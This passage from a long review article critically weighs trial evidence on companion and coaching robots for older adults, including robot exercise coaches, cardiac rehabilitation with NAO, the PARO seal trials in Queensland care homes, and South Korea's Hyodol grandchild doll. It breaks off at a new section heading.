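The human coaches scored higher on all four measures in the table, and each difference was statistically significant. The robot still averaged near the top of the scale for warmth, competence and enjoyment. The widest gap was in how useful people thought the game was, although both groups played the same game. The two groups did not differ detectably in their intention to play again.

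Their comments suggest why. An 84-year-old woman said the robot's constant "Excellent, excellent" motivated her. An 81-year-old gave the same praise little weight because "those are the words it has inside". She had been unsure whether she was moving correctly and whether the robot could detect this. Praise from a person normally implies the person was watching. Another woman, aged 91, could barely hear what the robot said.

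Čaić and colleagues also found that people who saw the coach as competent tended to find the game more enjoyable and more useful. Those who saw the coach as warm also tended to enjoy the game more, but warmth was not detectably linked to how useful they found it. All these ratings came from the same short interview, so they may partly reflect people's general mood. Still, they give designers little reason to put warmth ahead of competence.

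The comparison has a serious weakness. The human coaches worked at two centres and the robot at three others, so any difference between the centres could look like a difference between coaches. People with human coaches were also about five years younger on average. Čaić and colleagues did not compare how much the two groups moved, even though they recorded how long people played.

In laboratory work, people did better on a puzzle with a partner than alone, and equally well whether the partner was a human or a robot. They still found the human partner more credible and more present. If exercise works the same way, people could rate a robot coach below a human one and still do as many arm raises with it.

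People can be more sociable with a robot than with a human. Hata and colleagues describe a five-week study by Lima and co-workers in which 22 older adults did memory and language tasks. They averaged 4.1 social comments per session with a robot running on GPT-4o and 2.3 with human administrators. The robot may have made more small talk than the administrators, since people giving a test tend to keep to the script.

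### Heart patients on a treadmill

After a heart attack or heart surgery, patients at a clinic in Bogotá, Colombia, attend 36 exercise sessions, ideally twice a week for 18 weeks. In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Long-Term Cardiac Rehabilitation in the Real World*, Céspedes, Irfan and colleagues (2021) report that between 24 and 50 per cent of patients drop out of programmes like this. Over two and a half years, the researchers randomly assigned 30 of the clinic's patients to ordinary sessions or to sessions with NAO, a small humanoid robot.

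In both groups, sensors tracked patients' heart rate and walking, and a tablet prompted them to report how hard the exercise felt. In the robot group, NAO also greeted patients, encouraged them every five minutes ("You can do it!") and corrected them aloud when they looked down instead of straight ahead. If a patient's heart rate rose too high, the robot called for a doctor and waved until a staff member touched its head.

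This control condition is better than usual care alone because both groups had the sensors and the tablet, so these cannot explain a difference between the groups. But the controls received no spoken encouragement or posture corrections. The trial therefore tests the combined effect of everything the robot did, much of which a loudspeaker on the treadmill could also have done.

Three of the 15 patients with the robot dropped out, compared with five of the 15 controls. Céspedes and colleagues present this difference of two people as a 13.3-percentage-point improvement in adherence. Even if the robot had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about two out of three such trials.

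Patients who finished took 4.6 months on average with the robot and 4.7 months without it. Fourteen patients outside the study had taken 5.7 months, so being in a study may have mattered far more than having a robot. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because some early participants stopped at 18 weeks without completing all 36 sessions.

The main clinical measure was recovery heart rate, which is how far the pulse drops in the minute after exercise. A larger drop suggests a fitter heart. Between the first six sessions and the last six, the average drop increased by 136 per cent in the robot group and 68 per cent in the control group, but the difference in improvement was not significant (P = .23). These figures cover only the 11 robot patients and nine controls who finished. Six of the robot patients were obese and none of the controls were, so the groups were not alike at the start.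 Two controls whose recovery got worse also pulled down their group's average.

Patients and staff liked the robot. One patient said, "I feel more compelled to do the exercise because the robot is monitoring me." The lung patient who felt policed described much the same experience, but this patient welcomed it. Others found the robot repetitive and wanted it to use their names.

Irfan and colleagues then added a third group of 13 patients, whose NAO robot recognised their faces, used their names every few minutes and compared each session with the last. If a patient had missed a session, the robot mentioned it and added, "I hope everything is all right!" Comparing this group with the patients who had the original NAO roughly tests relational against plain coaching, over months and with patients who needed the exercise.

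The pandemic closed the programme in March 2020, before six of the 13 participants could finish. Six others finished and one dropped out. Irfan and colleagues found no conclusive evidence on adherence. Recovery heart rate rose by 110 per cent in this group, more than among the controls but less than with the plainer robot. They had predicted a larger rise than with the plainer robot.

That does not show personal talk held patients back. The third group started two years later and trained on faster, steeper treadmills, perhaps because staff had come to trust the robot's alarms or because these patients were fitter to begin with. The personal features also gave the robot more ways to fail. Patients liked the idea of them, but thought less of the robot and found it less useful when it failed to recognise people.

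### Practising movements after a stroke

Stroke patients often have to repeat movements many times to regain them. *Implementation and Evaluation of a Motivational Robotic Coach for Repetitive Stroke Rehabilitation* (2024) notes that patients' adherence tends to fall after they leave hospital, partly because they lose motivation. A robot that makes repetition less dull could help.

Carnevale, Raso and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Socially Assistive Robots in Rehabilitation Scenarios*, reviewed 20 studies covering 225 patients with various conditions. They conclude that these robots significantly improve adherence and movement, and count 70 per cent of the studies as showing substantial improvement. That count gives a study of one patient the same weight as a study of thirty, and at least three of the studies had only one patient. All four heart studies come from the team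 behind the Bogotá trial, and some patients appear in more than one of them.

The stroke studies mostly measured preferences and confidence. In one, 30 patients practised walking with a robot companion. Sixty per cent preferred to practise with it, and their confidence and motivation rose. In another, the NAO robot assessed the exercise movements of 15 stroke survivors with 81 per cent accuracy, and they also felt more confident. Neither result shows that patients practised more than they would have without a robot.

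In one experiment, Tapus and co-workers matched a robot's coaching style to whether the user was introverted or extroverted, and exercise performance improved. Carnevale and colleagues describe this as a finding about rehabilitation after a stroke, but their own table lists the participants as 11 healthy people aged 19 to 35. For healthy young adults, the task has little in common with relearning how to lift a cup after a stroke.

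Two other teams reported clinical gains on standard tests of arm movement. Carnevale and colleagues mention no comparison group when they describe these gains. A comparison group is essential because many patients regain some movement in the months after a stroke whatever they do. A useful trial would have one group exercise with a robot and another do the same exercises, with the same feedback, on a screen. It would count repetitions and test arm function.

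### A smile, a turn in the game and small talk

Recent experiments have varied smaller parts of a robot's behaviour. *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport* (Yueh, Lin and Lin, July 2026) studied 53 older adults in Taiwan, mostly women, with an average age of 71. Each played a 12-minute game with two small humanoid robots. Players performed an action, such as nodding or flapping their arms like wings, then named who should go next.

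One robot looked happy and the other unhappy. One was inclusive, choosing the participant about 75 per cent of the time, while the other was exclusive, choosing the participant about 25 per cent of the time and otherwise playing with the other robot. The happy robot was the inclusive one for half of the participants and the exclusive one for the rest.

People were readier to accept a robot with a happy face than one with an unhappy face (4.45 against 4.12 out of 5), and on average they also reported more rapport and trust. However, the unhappy face had furrowed brows and a wrinkled nose, and a neutral face appeared only in the practice round, so the scowl may account for as much of the difference as the smile does.

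The results for inclusive behaviour are harder to interpret. Yueh and colleagues conclude that it increased rapport and trust, but the happy robot that included people averaged 4.48 out of 6 for trust, while the happy robot that mostly ignored them averaged 5.13. Different groups rated the two robots, and the group that met the happy, exclusive robot was slightly more accepting of robots before the game began, which could explain some of the gap. The study doesn't show that including people builds trust, but it also gives designers no good reason to make a robot ignore them.

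Participants also gave more turns to the exclusive robot than to the inclusive one (6.4 versus 5.3). Several explained that they wanted everyone to have a fair chance to play. They were clearly responding to the robots socially, as players who deserved a turn. The study did not measure whether this made anyone more willing to exercise.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States are using language models to make robot coaches more conversational. In a 2025 pilot study, Hata and colleagues had three women aged 61 to 80 lift weights with Pepper, a humanoid robot, once a week for up to four weeks. In each session they met a "social buddy", which chatted through GPT-4o and did the exercises alongside them, and a "coach", which corrected them but did not chat or demonstrate.

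The women consistently rated the buddy as warmer than the coach and the two as about equally competent. At first most had no clear preference, but by the second week most preferred the coach. "It's distracting to talk while exercising," one of them said. Another liked to chat when she was fresh and wanted strict instructions when she was tired. They also wanted the coach to demonstrate the exercises as the buddy did. Three people are too few to establish a general pattern, but the shift is a reason for caution about ten-minute comparisons like the California one on relational talk, because people may like a style at first and find it annoying once they know what they came to do.

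In a later study at the same university, Hata (2026) tried a conversational robot with ten people aged 59 and over (*Examining Engagement and Motivation in a Conversational Robotic Exercise Coach*). A human operator worked behind the scenes to make the conversation natural. Participants with low motivation rated the sessions highly, which is encouraging because they are the people a coach most needs to reach. Hata suggests that such coaches can make exercise more enjoyable. She would need to compare the robot with a coach that could not converse to find out whether conversation made the sessions more enjoyable or brought people back more often.

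### Which features change exercise

Continuous feedback produces one of the clearest measured improvements in exercise, and it need not be humanlike. In a study by Avioz-Sarig and co-workers of a robot that trains older adults, cited by Hata and colleagues, people succeeded at 80 per cent of the exercises when feedback was continuous and 64 per cent when it came only at the end of each exercise. Timely corrections can come from a friendly voice, a beep or an arrow on a screen.

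| What changed | Effect on ratings | Effect on exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Relational talk added | More enjoyable, better companion and coach (Fasola and Matarić) | Inconclusive in heart patients (Irfan and colleagues) |
| Physical robot instead of a screen | More enjoyable, useful and present (Fasola and Matarić) | 69% of exercises correct, against 57% (Salomons, reported by Hata and colleagues) |
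| Human coach instead of a robot | Warmer and more competent (Čaić and colleagues) | Not compared |
| Happy face instead of an unhappy one | More accepted (Yueh and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Robot added to heart rehabilitation | Patients and staff approved (Céspedes and colleagues) | Two fewer dropouts out of 15, which could easily be chance |
| Continuous feedback instead of delayed | Not reported here | 80% success, against 64% (Avioz-Sarig, reported by Hata and colleagues) |

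Of the humanlike features, a physical body has the best evidence for changing exercise behaviour. With a physical robot, people do more exercises correctly and use a weight programme for longer. In Mann and colleagues' comparison of a robot with a tablet, people were also more willing to do a relaxation exercise for the robot. These findings don't show that people exercise more over months, or that a body helps because it feels like company.

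The evidence so far on relational talk, happy faces and human warmth concerns what users like. These features may still matter for exercise, since people are unlikely to keep up sessions that bore them. Fasola and Matarić's robot could already count arm raises and breaks. A trial could run it for several months, with half of the users hearing praise and jokes and the other half hearing only prompt corrections. This would show whether the people who enjoy their sessions more also attend more of them.

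## A robotic seal compared with the same seal switched off

PARO, a robot developed in Japan, can keep people company without speaking. It looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Sensors let it respond to the person holding it by moving its tail and flippers, opening and closing its eyes, and making sounds like those of a real seal pup. Researchers have used it in more dementia studies than any other pet-like robot.

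The robotic seal PARO doesn't look human, but it has a body, eyes and responsive movements, which help make a machine seem like somebody. It doesn't speak or take on a human role, so studies of PARO can show what people gain from social presence without conversation. The animal form also avoids some of the risks of a humanlike robot. Few people would ask PARO for medical advice, such as whether chest pain can wait, and it cannot give unsafe instructions, such as telling someone to take a second pill.

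### Why the switched-off seal is a strong comparator

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of PARO with 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. Over half of care-home residents with dementia have symptoms such as agitation, and staff often turn to drugs first, despite their side effects. Visits from real animals can help, but some residents fear them, and not every home can look after an animal.

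The residents averaged about 85 years old, and three-quarters were women. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes rather than individuals, because residents of the same home might have come across a seal meant for someone else. Nine homes received PARO, ten received a PARO with its robotic features disabled, and nine continued with usual care.

Three afternoons a week for ten weeks, a research assistant handed each resident a seal, repeated a standard introduction and let them use it as they liked for 15 minutes. Residents had about 26 of the 30 planned sessions with the working seal and about 24 with the switched-off one.

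The switched-off seal is an active comparator. It is as soft as the working seal, looks like the same baby animal and came with the same visits, but it doesn't move, make sounds or respond. Any advantage of the working seal should therefore come from its lifelike behaviour or from chance. The trials with lung and heart patients had no comparator as closely matched.

The sessions in this study also had no facilitator. In earlier PARO studies a person guided them, which made it hard to tell whether residents were responding to the seal or to the guide.

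Switching off the seal removes its movements, sounds and responses all at once, so the trial can't show which matters. A third seal that moved at random, regardless of what residents did, would have tested whether they care about getting a response.

### More looking and talking, but no better mood

Research assistants filmed the residents before the trial, during weeks 1, 5 and 10, and in week 15, after the sessions had ended. In the two seal groups, they filmed for 15 minutes before the resident received the seal and 15 minutes with it. Coders timed how long each resident looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed signs of emotion or agitation. The main results after ten weeks were as follows.

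| Outcome | Working seal against switched-off seal | Working seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (*d* = 0.61) | Not compared |
| Talking | More (*d* = 0.29) | Not compared |
| Physical engagement, such as handling the seal | No significant difference | Not compared |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (*d* = 0.20) |
| Neutral expression | No significant difference | Less (*d* = 0.18) |
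| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less (*d* = 0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The clearest difference was in how much residents looked at the seal. The average resident with the working seal looked at it more than about 73 per cent of those with the switched-off one did. For mood and agitation, the confidence intervals are compatible with a small advantage for the working seal, up to a *d* of roughly 0.3 for pleasure and 0.2 for agitation on video, but not with a medium-sized one.

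Residents with the working seal did not show significantly more pleasure than those with the switched-off seal (P = .10), and this comparison is the direct test of lifelike behaviour. Only the working seal produced significantly more pleasure than usual care, but that does not show that lifelike behaviour made the difference. Both seals reduced neutral expressions compared with usual care, by about the same amount.

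Residents enjoyed the working seal more at first. In week 1, its advantage in pleasure over the switched-off seal was medium-sized (*d* = 0.59), but by week 5 the gap had shrunk by about 70 per cent and was no longer significant. Residents apparently kept watching the working seal after most of the extra pleasure had worn off, as its advantage in how much they looked at it was *d* = 0.59 in week 1 and 0.68 in week 10. A one-week trial would have greatly overstated PARO's benefit for mood. By week 15, neither seal had any lasting benefit for mood or agitation, as measured on video.

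In week 5, residents with the working seal also showed slightly more anger than those with the switched-off one, although a P value of .047 among so many comparisons is weak evidence. The videos suggest that a few residents accounted for the difference. They became angry when PARO interrupted what they were doing, when other residents kept handling it, or when the assistant took it away. Anger at losing the seal could be a sign of attachment, but people can also be annoyed when any pleasant activity ends.

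Care staff rated how often each resident had been agitated over the previous two weeks, on a scale from 14 to 70. These ratings may not match the videos, because a resident can be calmer for 15 minutes with a seal and just as agitated as before for the rest of the day. The ratings were also a poor test of PARO because residents began at about 30, which left many of them little room to improve, and because many staff did not complete the forms. The average changes Moyle and colleagues report cover only about half of the residents.

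Armbands that recorded movement provided a little more evidence for PARO. Moyle, Jones and colleagues report in *Effect of a robotic seal on the motor activity and sleep patterns* that daytime physical activity fell by about 0.6 hours more over ten weeks with the working seal than with the switched-off one. They treat this as a possible sign of less agitation, because agitated people with dementia often wander or pace. But residents with the working seal started at 2.2 hours a day and fell to 1.6, while those with the switched-off seal stayed at 1.4. The gap may have narrowed only because the working-seal group happened to start high. Only 42 per cent of residents wore the armband long enough during the day for their data to count. Residents with the working seal also took fewer steps at night, but they did not sleep significantly longer.

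### What a calmer resident costs

Mervin, Moyle and colleagues (2018) used the same trial to compare the two seals' value for money in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Using PARO, a Therapeutic Robotic Seal, to Reduce Agitation*. They divided each seal's extra cost per resident by the points it took off the staff-rated agitation score, both relative to usual care.

| | Working seal | Switched-off seal |
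|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per resident | $50.47 | $37.26 |
| Cost per point of agitation averted | $13.01 | $12.85 |

The switched-off seal cost marginally less per point of reduction in agitation. The implied reductions were about 3.9 points for the working seal and 2.9 for the switched-off one, but neither was statistically significant, so a home that buys a seal to reduce agitation may get no benefit for its money. The ranking also depends on which estimates are used. The main trial paper gives adjusted estimates of 1.9 and 0.9 points for the same outcome. With those estimates, the working seal costs about $27 per point and the switched-off one $41, which reverses the order.

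The costs are more useful than the ratios. The working seal cost only about $13 more per resident than the switched-off one, and Mervin and colleagues note that both cost much less per point than earlier estimates for group activities and sensory therapies. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a home with limited resources can use a soft toy. They recommend PARO for times when staff are busy, and warn against using it to replace staff time. However, they compared PARO with a switched-off PARO, and an ordinary soft toy may not have the same weight or feel.

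### Whether engagement is a benefit in itself

Supporters of PARO can reply that engagement matters in dementia even when mood scores don't change. Moyle and colleagues regard the extra looking as a clinically relevant advantage because the residents otherwise did so little. Before and after the ten weeks, most were probably sitting, lying down, asleep or walking aimlessly. For someone who spends the afternoon this way, a few minutes of watching and talking to a seal may be worth having for its own sake. A person with severe dementia may also enjoy something without showing it in a way a coder would notice.

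Engagement may also help other people connect with the resident. In *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, care-home staff and relatives described robotic pets as a way to connect with withdrawn residents. One recreation officer said the pets helped staff get into the rooms of residents who wouldn't normally let them in, and staff could then sit down and talk. Staff also described a resident who wandered constantly but relaxed when she was with a pet.

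The Queensland trial gives this argument only limited support. It found no evidence that residents used the working seal to engage with other people more than they used the switched-off one, but the sessions were for one person at a time, which left little opportunity for conversation. A switched-off seal might also bring a visit from a recreation officer.

Staff have their own reasons to want residents absorbed in the seal. In *It is a matter of convenience*, a Swedish study of technology in eldercare, one participant said that robotic cats calm and engage people, and that "We get a calmer working environment." Calm may suit both residents and staff, but it can also hide a resident's need for human company. Staff should therefore ask what the resident would otherwise have been doing, because replacing an hour asleep in a chair is very different from replacing a visit. A separate question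 is whether it is deceptive to comfort someone with the seal when they may believe it is alive.

*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* also found a benefit for caregivers. The researchers randomly assigned six facilities to self-directed PARO sessions once or three times a week for a month. Among 85 participants, caregiver burden fell significantly with three sessions a week (P = .030), while the improvement in residents' symptoms was not significant (P = .068). More sessions gave residents more time holding an object and more exposure to lifelike behaviour, and the trial could not separate these effects because it did not include a switched-off seal.

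Another reply is that Moyle and colleagues tested PARO under poor conditions. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends structured sessions with trained facilitators over leaving a robot in a common room. The Queensland sessions followed a fixed schedule but had no facilitator, and a skilled one might help residents benefit more from a seal that responds. To test this, researchers would have to give facilitators both the working seal and the switched-off one. Comparing guided PARO sessions only with usual care would not show whether any benefit came from the seal's responses.

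Two reviews that combine several trials don't show how much of a care robot's effect a switched-off robot would also have had. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* pooled six studies with 650 people and found that care robots reduced behavioural and psychological symptoms by 0.44 on a scale similar to *d*. But the 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.42 to 1.30, so a new programme could plausibly make symptoms worse or improve them greatly. *From Dogs to Robots*, which compared kinds of pet therapy, found that robotic pets had a favourable but non-significant effect on depression.

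### Quieter and livelier robots

In 2025, researchers in Shanghai registered a trial that would have tested liveliness in a different way, using LOVOT, a home robot that its makers designed to foster attachment. *Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* reports that LOVOT moves around by itself and shows emotion through its eyes and sounds but cannot hold a conversation.

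ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being (RoSEW)* describes the original plan. Sixty care-home residents would spend a month with a quiet LOVOT robot, an active one or no robot. The quiet one would stay still, purr when touched and move its eyes slightly when something moved nearby. The active one would approach people, follow them, seek eye contact and respond to voices. Residents given a robot would spend 20 to 30 minutes a day with it, five days a week. The residents would report on their loneliness and depression.

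Unlike the switched-off PARO, the quiet LOVOT still responds to touch, so the trial would have compared a robot that only responds to people with one that starts interactions. A robot that starts interactions may reach withdrawn people, but it may also bother those who want to be left alone, as the iRobi's turning head bothered one lung patient.

By November 2025 the researchers had replaced this plan under the same registration number. Tundra Space's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* describes a comparison of a personalised LOVOT with a standard one. A protocol from Chang specifies 100 participants aged 65 or over at a centre in Fuzhou, with 16 sessions over eight weeks. In the personalised group, participants choose the robot's voice and eyes in a ceremony meant to build attachment. The standard robot keeps its outgoing default behaviour,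 so the new design no longer compares a quiet robot with an active one. Follow-ups one and three months after the sessions could show whether loneliness returns once the robot has gone, though the planned measures don't include grief. The researchers have published no results for either design, and it is unclear whether they carried out the first.

Other recent evidence suggests that a lively robot can lose its appeal. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (2026), Baisch and Kolling found that people who used a robotic dinosaur for longer tended to accept it less, especially if they were lonely. They suggest that interacting with it may have made people more aware of their loneliness. It is equally possible that lonely people hoped for more from it.

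Robotic cats and dogs have also been tested in private homes. Psychiatric News Alert's *Robot Pets May Improve Positive Affect in Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (2025) reports a four-week trial by Albert and co-workers with 50 pairs, each made up of an older person and a caregiver. Twenty-four of the older people had dementia. Half of the older people chose a robotic cat, dog, kitten or puppy at the start, and the others received one when the trial ended.

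Positive emotion scores rose from 40.7 to 45.9 with a robotic pet and fell from 43.7 to 41.6 without one. Negative emotions fell slightly in both groups, with no difference between them. Caregivers supplied all the ratings and would have known whether there was a robotic cat in the house, so if they expected it to help, they may have rated positive emotions higher. The pet group also started about three points lower, so part of its gain may have been a return to normal.

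Even people who did not engage with their pet showed it to visitors and talked about it. Albert and co-workers therefore describe the pets as "an environmental stimulus as much as an interaction partner". A purring cat may give people more to talk about than a stuffed one, but this trial compared it with no pet. The researchers recommend comparing it with a stuffed animal next time, which would extend Moyle and colleagues' care-home test to private homes.

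## A talking doll that acts as a grandchild

Hyodol is a doll that South Korean local governments give to older people living alone. It looks like a small boy or girl and has a soft body about the size of a baby. Unlike PARO, which doesn't speak or play the part of a family member, Hyodol talks to its user as a fond grandchild might.

Kim Ji-hee, who heads the company that makes Hyodol, based some of its lines on interviews with older people. She believes that many older Koreans, who worked hard all their lives to provide for their families, feel empty once nobody needs them, so she gave the doll a character that depends on its user. When someone comes home, it says, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." It asks for a pat on the head or a share of a snack, though it cannot eat, and tells users that it loves them. The doll is very openly designed to form a relationship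 with its user. It plays a generic grandchild rather than the user's own, which may matter where laws restrict AI that imitates relatives.

About 14,500 of the dolls are in use in South Korea, according to the company's figure in The Star's *In ageing South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). Few users bought their own. When almost 6,000 dolls were in circulation, over 90 per cent had reached users through publicly funded institutions, according to research by Shin and Jeon presented in Lee's *Effects of companion robots for socially isolated older adults*.

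### Reminders, check-ins and a line to welfare staff

Sensors in the doll's head, ears, hands and body detect touch, and microphones and motion sensors detect speech and movement. The doll reminds users to eat, exercise and take their medicine. After a medicine reminder, it asks the user to hold its hand once they have taken the dose, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*. Holding its hand does not prove that the user took the medicine, but it turns a chore into a small social interaction.

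The doll also asks every day about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep. It can play songs, run quizzes and read religious texts. Current versions use ChatGPT alongside the scripted lines, so users can start a conversation on any topic. In an emergency, they can call for help through the doll. Smart City Korea's *Delivered AI companion robot (Hyodol) to households living alone in Jangam-dong, Uijeongbu-si* describes a scheme in which holding the doll's hand for more than three seconds sends a message to a guardian or official.

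Relatives and welfare staff can follow the check-ins through an app. If a user reports poor sleep and missed meals for several days, a social worker can phone or visit. *The Robotic Multi-Care Network*, a field study of Hyodol, found that the doll changed and redistributed the work of care staff but did not replace them. Some users saw it as a grandchild, and others as a way to reach their caregivers. As with the iRobi in New Zealand, any measured effect of the doll includes the effect of the people who follow up on its check-ins.

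### Six months with 278 users

*Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest detailed study of Hyodol's effects. It followed 278 people in rural areas of South Korea with few medical services. Their average age was 80.7, almost nine in ten were women, 93 per cent lived alone, and half had no formal education. Participants answered questionnaires when they received the doll and again about six months later.

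| Measure | At the start | About six months later | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0 to 15, lower is better) | 6.69 | 5.05 | 0.41 |
| Loneliness (20 to 80, lower is better) | 44.0 | 41.3 | 0.29 |
| Self-reported adherence (0 to 20, higher is better) | 11.2 | 12.2 | 0.34 |

All three changes were statistically significant and small to moderate in size. The number of people at high risk of depression, meaning a score of 10 or more, fell from 92 to 51. A second depression questionnaire showed a smaller improvement (0.22).

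The study had no control group, so nobody knows how these people would have fared without a doll. The first survey took place between December and March, and the second between July and November. Older people who live alone in the countryside may well feel better in September than in January, and Jung and colleagues list the season among the possible explanations for the change. They also cite earlier research in which depression fell less among people who used Hyodol during the pandemic than among those who used it before, which suggests that before-and-after scores partly reflect other things happening in users' lives.

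Participants also began receiving home care at about the same time as the doll arrived. Psychological researchers interviewed them by video to assess and counsel them, and some participants later spoke to a psychiatrist. For a widow who spends most days alone, a regular visitor and a long conversation with a psychologist could easily account for a 1.6-point drop on the depression scale.

Another problem is that Jung and colleagues selected participants after the dolls were already in people's homes, and included only users who had agreed to remote mental health care. Anyone who had sent the doll back in the first week would probably have been left out, so the high satisfaction score (3.16 out of 4) may be a poor guide to how a typical older person would take to the doll. In *Predicting Older Adults' Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025), only 40.8 per cent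 of 191 older users of assistive robots actively interacted with them.

When a participant completed only one of the two surveys, the researchers used that score for both, which assumes no change. They call this conservative, which is true unless the people who missed the second survey had got worse.

The adherence result is the weakest of the three because it relies on users' own reports of forgotten, skipped or altered doses, and the gain was one point out of 20. In the chatbot trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, effects were large when patients reported their own adherence and close to zero when researchers checked pharmacy refills. People who have told a doll for six months that they took their pills may also be more likely to tell a researcher the same.

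### More chat, less depression?

Jung and colleagues also examined four kinds of use among 170 people. Only free chat had a significant link to depression (P = .030); stroking and patting the doll did not. The 21 people who most often started a free chat improved by 4.7 points on the depression scale, while the 22 who did so least improved by 1.0. The conversation may have helped, or people whose mood was lifting may have felt more like talking. Those who chatted most may also have been more depressed at the start, with more room to improve.

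A smaller study, *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* (Lee, Baek and Park, 2026), gives reason to doubt that more conversation is always better. Twelve people used a ChatGPT version of Hyodol for eight months. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men on low incomes and four were adults with disabilities. The researchers chose people who talked to the doll regularly and analysed 13,403 pieces of dialogue. Loneliness eased modestly in some of the older adults and people with disabilities who chatted a moderate amount. As a group, the middle-aged men chatted the most, one of them about 20 times a day, yet several were as lonely as before or lonelier. Talking to a doll may have reminded them of what was missing, as Baisch and Kolling suspected of lonely people with a robotic dinosaur. Or they may have talked so much because their lives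 were getting worse.

### The users with clinical depression

Fourteen of the 278 participants had significant depressive symptoms according to the clinical interviews, and none of their average scores changed significantly. Their depression score fell from 9.3 to 8.1 on the main scale (P = .37) but rose from 5.1 to 6.9 on the second questionnaire, and their loneliness barely changed. Their self-reported adherence rose by 1.1 points, about as much as in the full group, but with so few people the increase could easily be due to chance.

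Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that people with clinical depression respond less well to the doll, but a sample of 14 people is too small to establish that. Their standardised improvement on the main scale was 0.31 (confidence interval −0.37 to 0.98), compared with 0.41 for everyone, so they may have got worse, stayed the same or improved more than the others. The paper is still right to advise that someone with moderate or severe depression may need medication or other treatment as well as a doll.

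### Trials with a control group

The best controlled evidence on a talking companion for older people at home is *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), a trial of 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo. About half, chosen at random, had a small humanoid robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, while the rest received nothing until the study was over. The 68 who finished averaged 82 years old, and 64 were women.

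Loneliness fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, measured on the same scale as in the Hyodol study. The estimated effect of 3.1 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is small, with a *d* of roughly 0.3. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial around a difference of seven points, which they considered meaningful, and the confidence interval rules out an effect that large. Well-being improved by 1.9 points out of 25 relative to the controls. Depression did not change significantly, though the trial was too small to exclude a modest benefit.

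When a participant spoke to BOCCO emo, the message went to a trained human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak aloud. Operators worked in shifts around the clock, and participants exchanged messages about five times a day. Relatives could also type messages for the robot to read out. A 90-year-old woman wrote that "the conversation with BOCCO was similar to interpersonal communication", which makes sense because a person was writing the replies. The trial shows that the whole service made people somewhat less lonely than no service, but not that a doll running on ChatGPT would do the same, or that the robot did more than the same operators could have done by telephone.

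There is little controlled evidence on Hyodol itself. Lee presents a six-week study by Jang and co-workers of older people with cognitive decline. Among those with very mild impairment, depression scores fell from 4.67 to 2.78 in the nine people with a doll (P = .040) and rose, though not significantly, from 1.71 to 2.86 in the 21 without one. The doll may not explain these changes, because the two groups started far apart and ended almost level, which tends to happen when one group has by chance had a bad week before the first test and the other a good one. People with greater impairment showed no significant change in depression. The middle group improved on a test of cognitive function, but the researchers examined three outcomes in three groups, so one or two positive results would not be surprising by chance alone.

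The manufacturer, Hyodol, lists 14 studies of its doll from 2019 to 2023. Only one has "randomized controlled trial" in its title, and it measured effects on relatives rather than users. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Social Robot by Family Caregivers* (2022) studied 27 people looking after a family member with cognitive impairment, some with the help of a social robot for six weeks. The caregivers' overall burden did not fall significantly (P = .49), but one part of it, the strain of the caregiving role, fell in the group with the robot (P = .042).

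Newer results are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month controlled study of 60 older adults living alone. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the half who had an AI care robot, which the review does not name. The review also covers a 2026 study of Hyodol, in which loneliness and depression fell in some groups of users, but not significantly.

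### Does it help to be a grandchild?

No study has compared the doll acting as a grandchild with the same doll in a plainer role. Jung and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether being called "Grandma" had any effect on users beyond that of the reminders, counselling and welfare staff.

Machines without a family role have produced similar-looking gains. The same scoping review describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which those who often used an ordinary smart speaker were less lonely two months later. In another study, 50 older people with chronic pain followed spoken routines on a voice assistant twice a day for 12 weeks, and loneliness fell in the group with the fuller version. South Jeolla, a province in south-western South Korea, gave dog-shaped care robots to 100 older people living alone. *AI robot dogs show clear results in easing depression* (Kim, 2026) reports that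 their depression scores also fell and their medication adherence rose. Before-and-after gains are therefore no evidence that the grandchild role helps, though these studies don't prove that it is useless, because their participants and methods differed.

Users do not always treat the doll as a grandchild. In the eight-month study by Lee, Baek and Park, the older adults treated it as family. The middle-aged men treated it as a friend or colleague, and one suggested they smoke together. Participants with disabilities treated it as an understanding companion who might pray with them. People seem able to bond with the doll without seeing it as a grandchild, so perhaps a talking object that starts conversations and always responds patiently is enough.

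The company could test this with the existing doll by giving half of a group of new users the present script and the other half a script without the grandchild role. In the second script, the doll would still use their name, give the same reminders and ask the same daily questions, but it would never call them Grandma or claim to have waited for them. Welfare staff would follow up both groups in the same way, and pharmacy records would show whether the grandchild script got more people to take their medicine. A third script could keep the family role but drop the neediness, to test Kim Ji-hee's idea that older people benefit from feeling needed.

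### Blankets, hats and a family name

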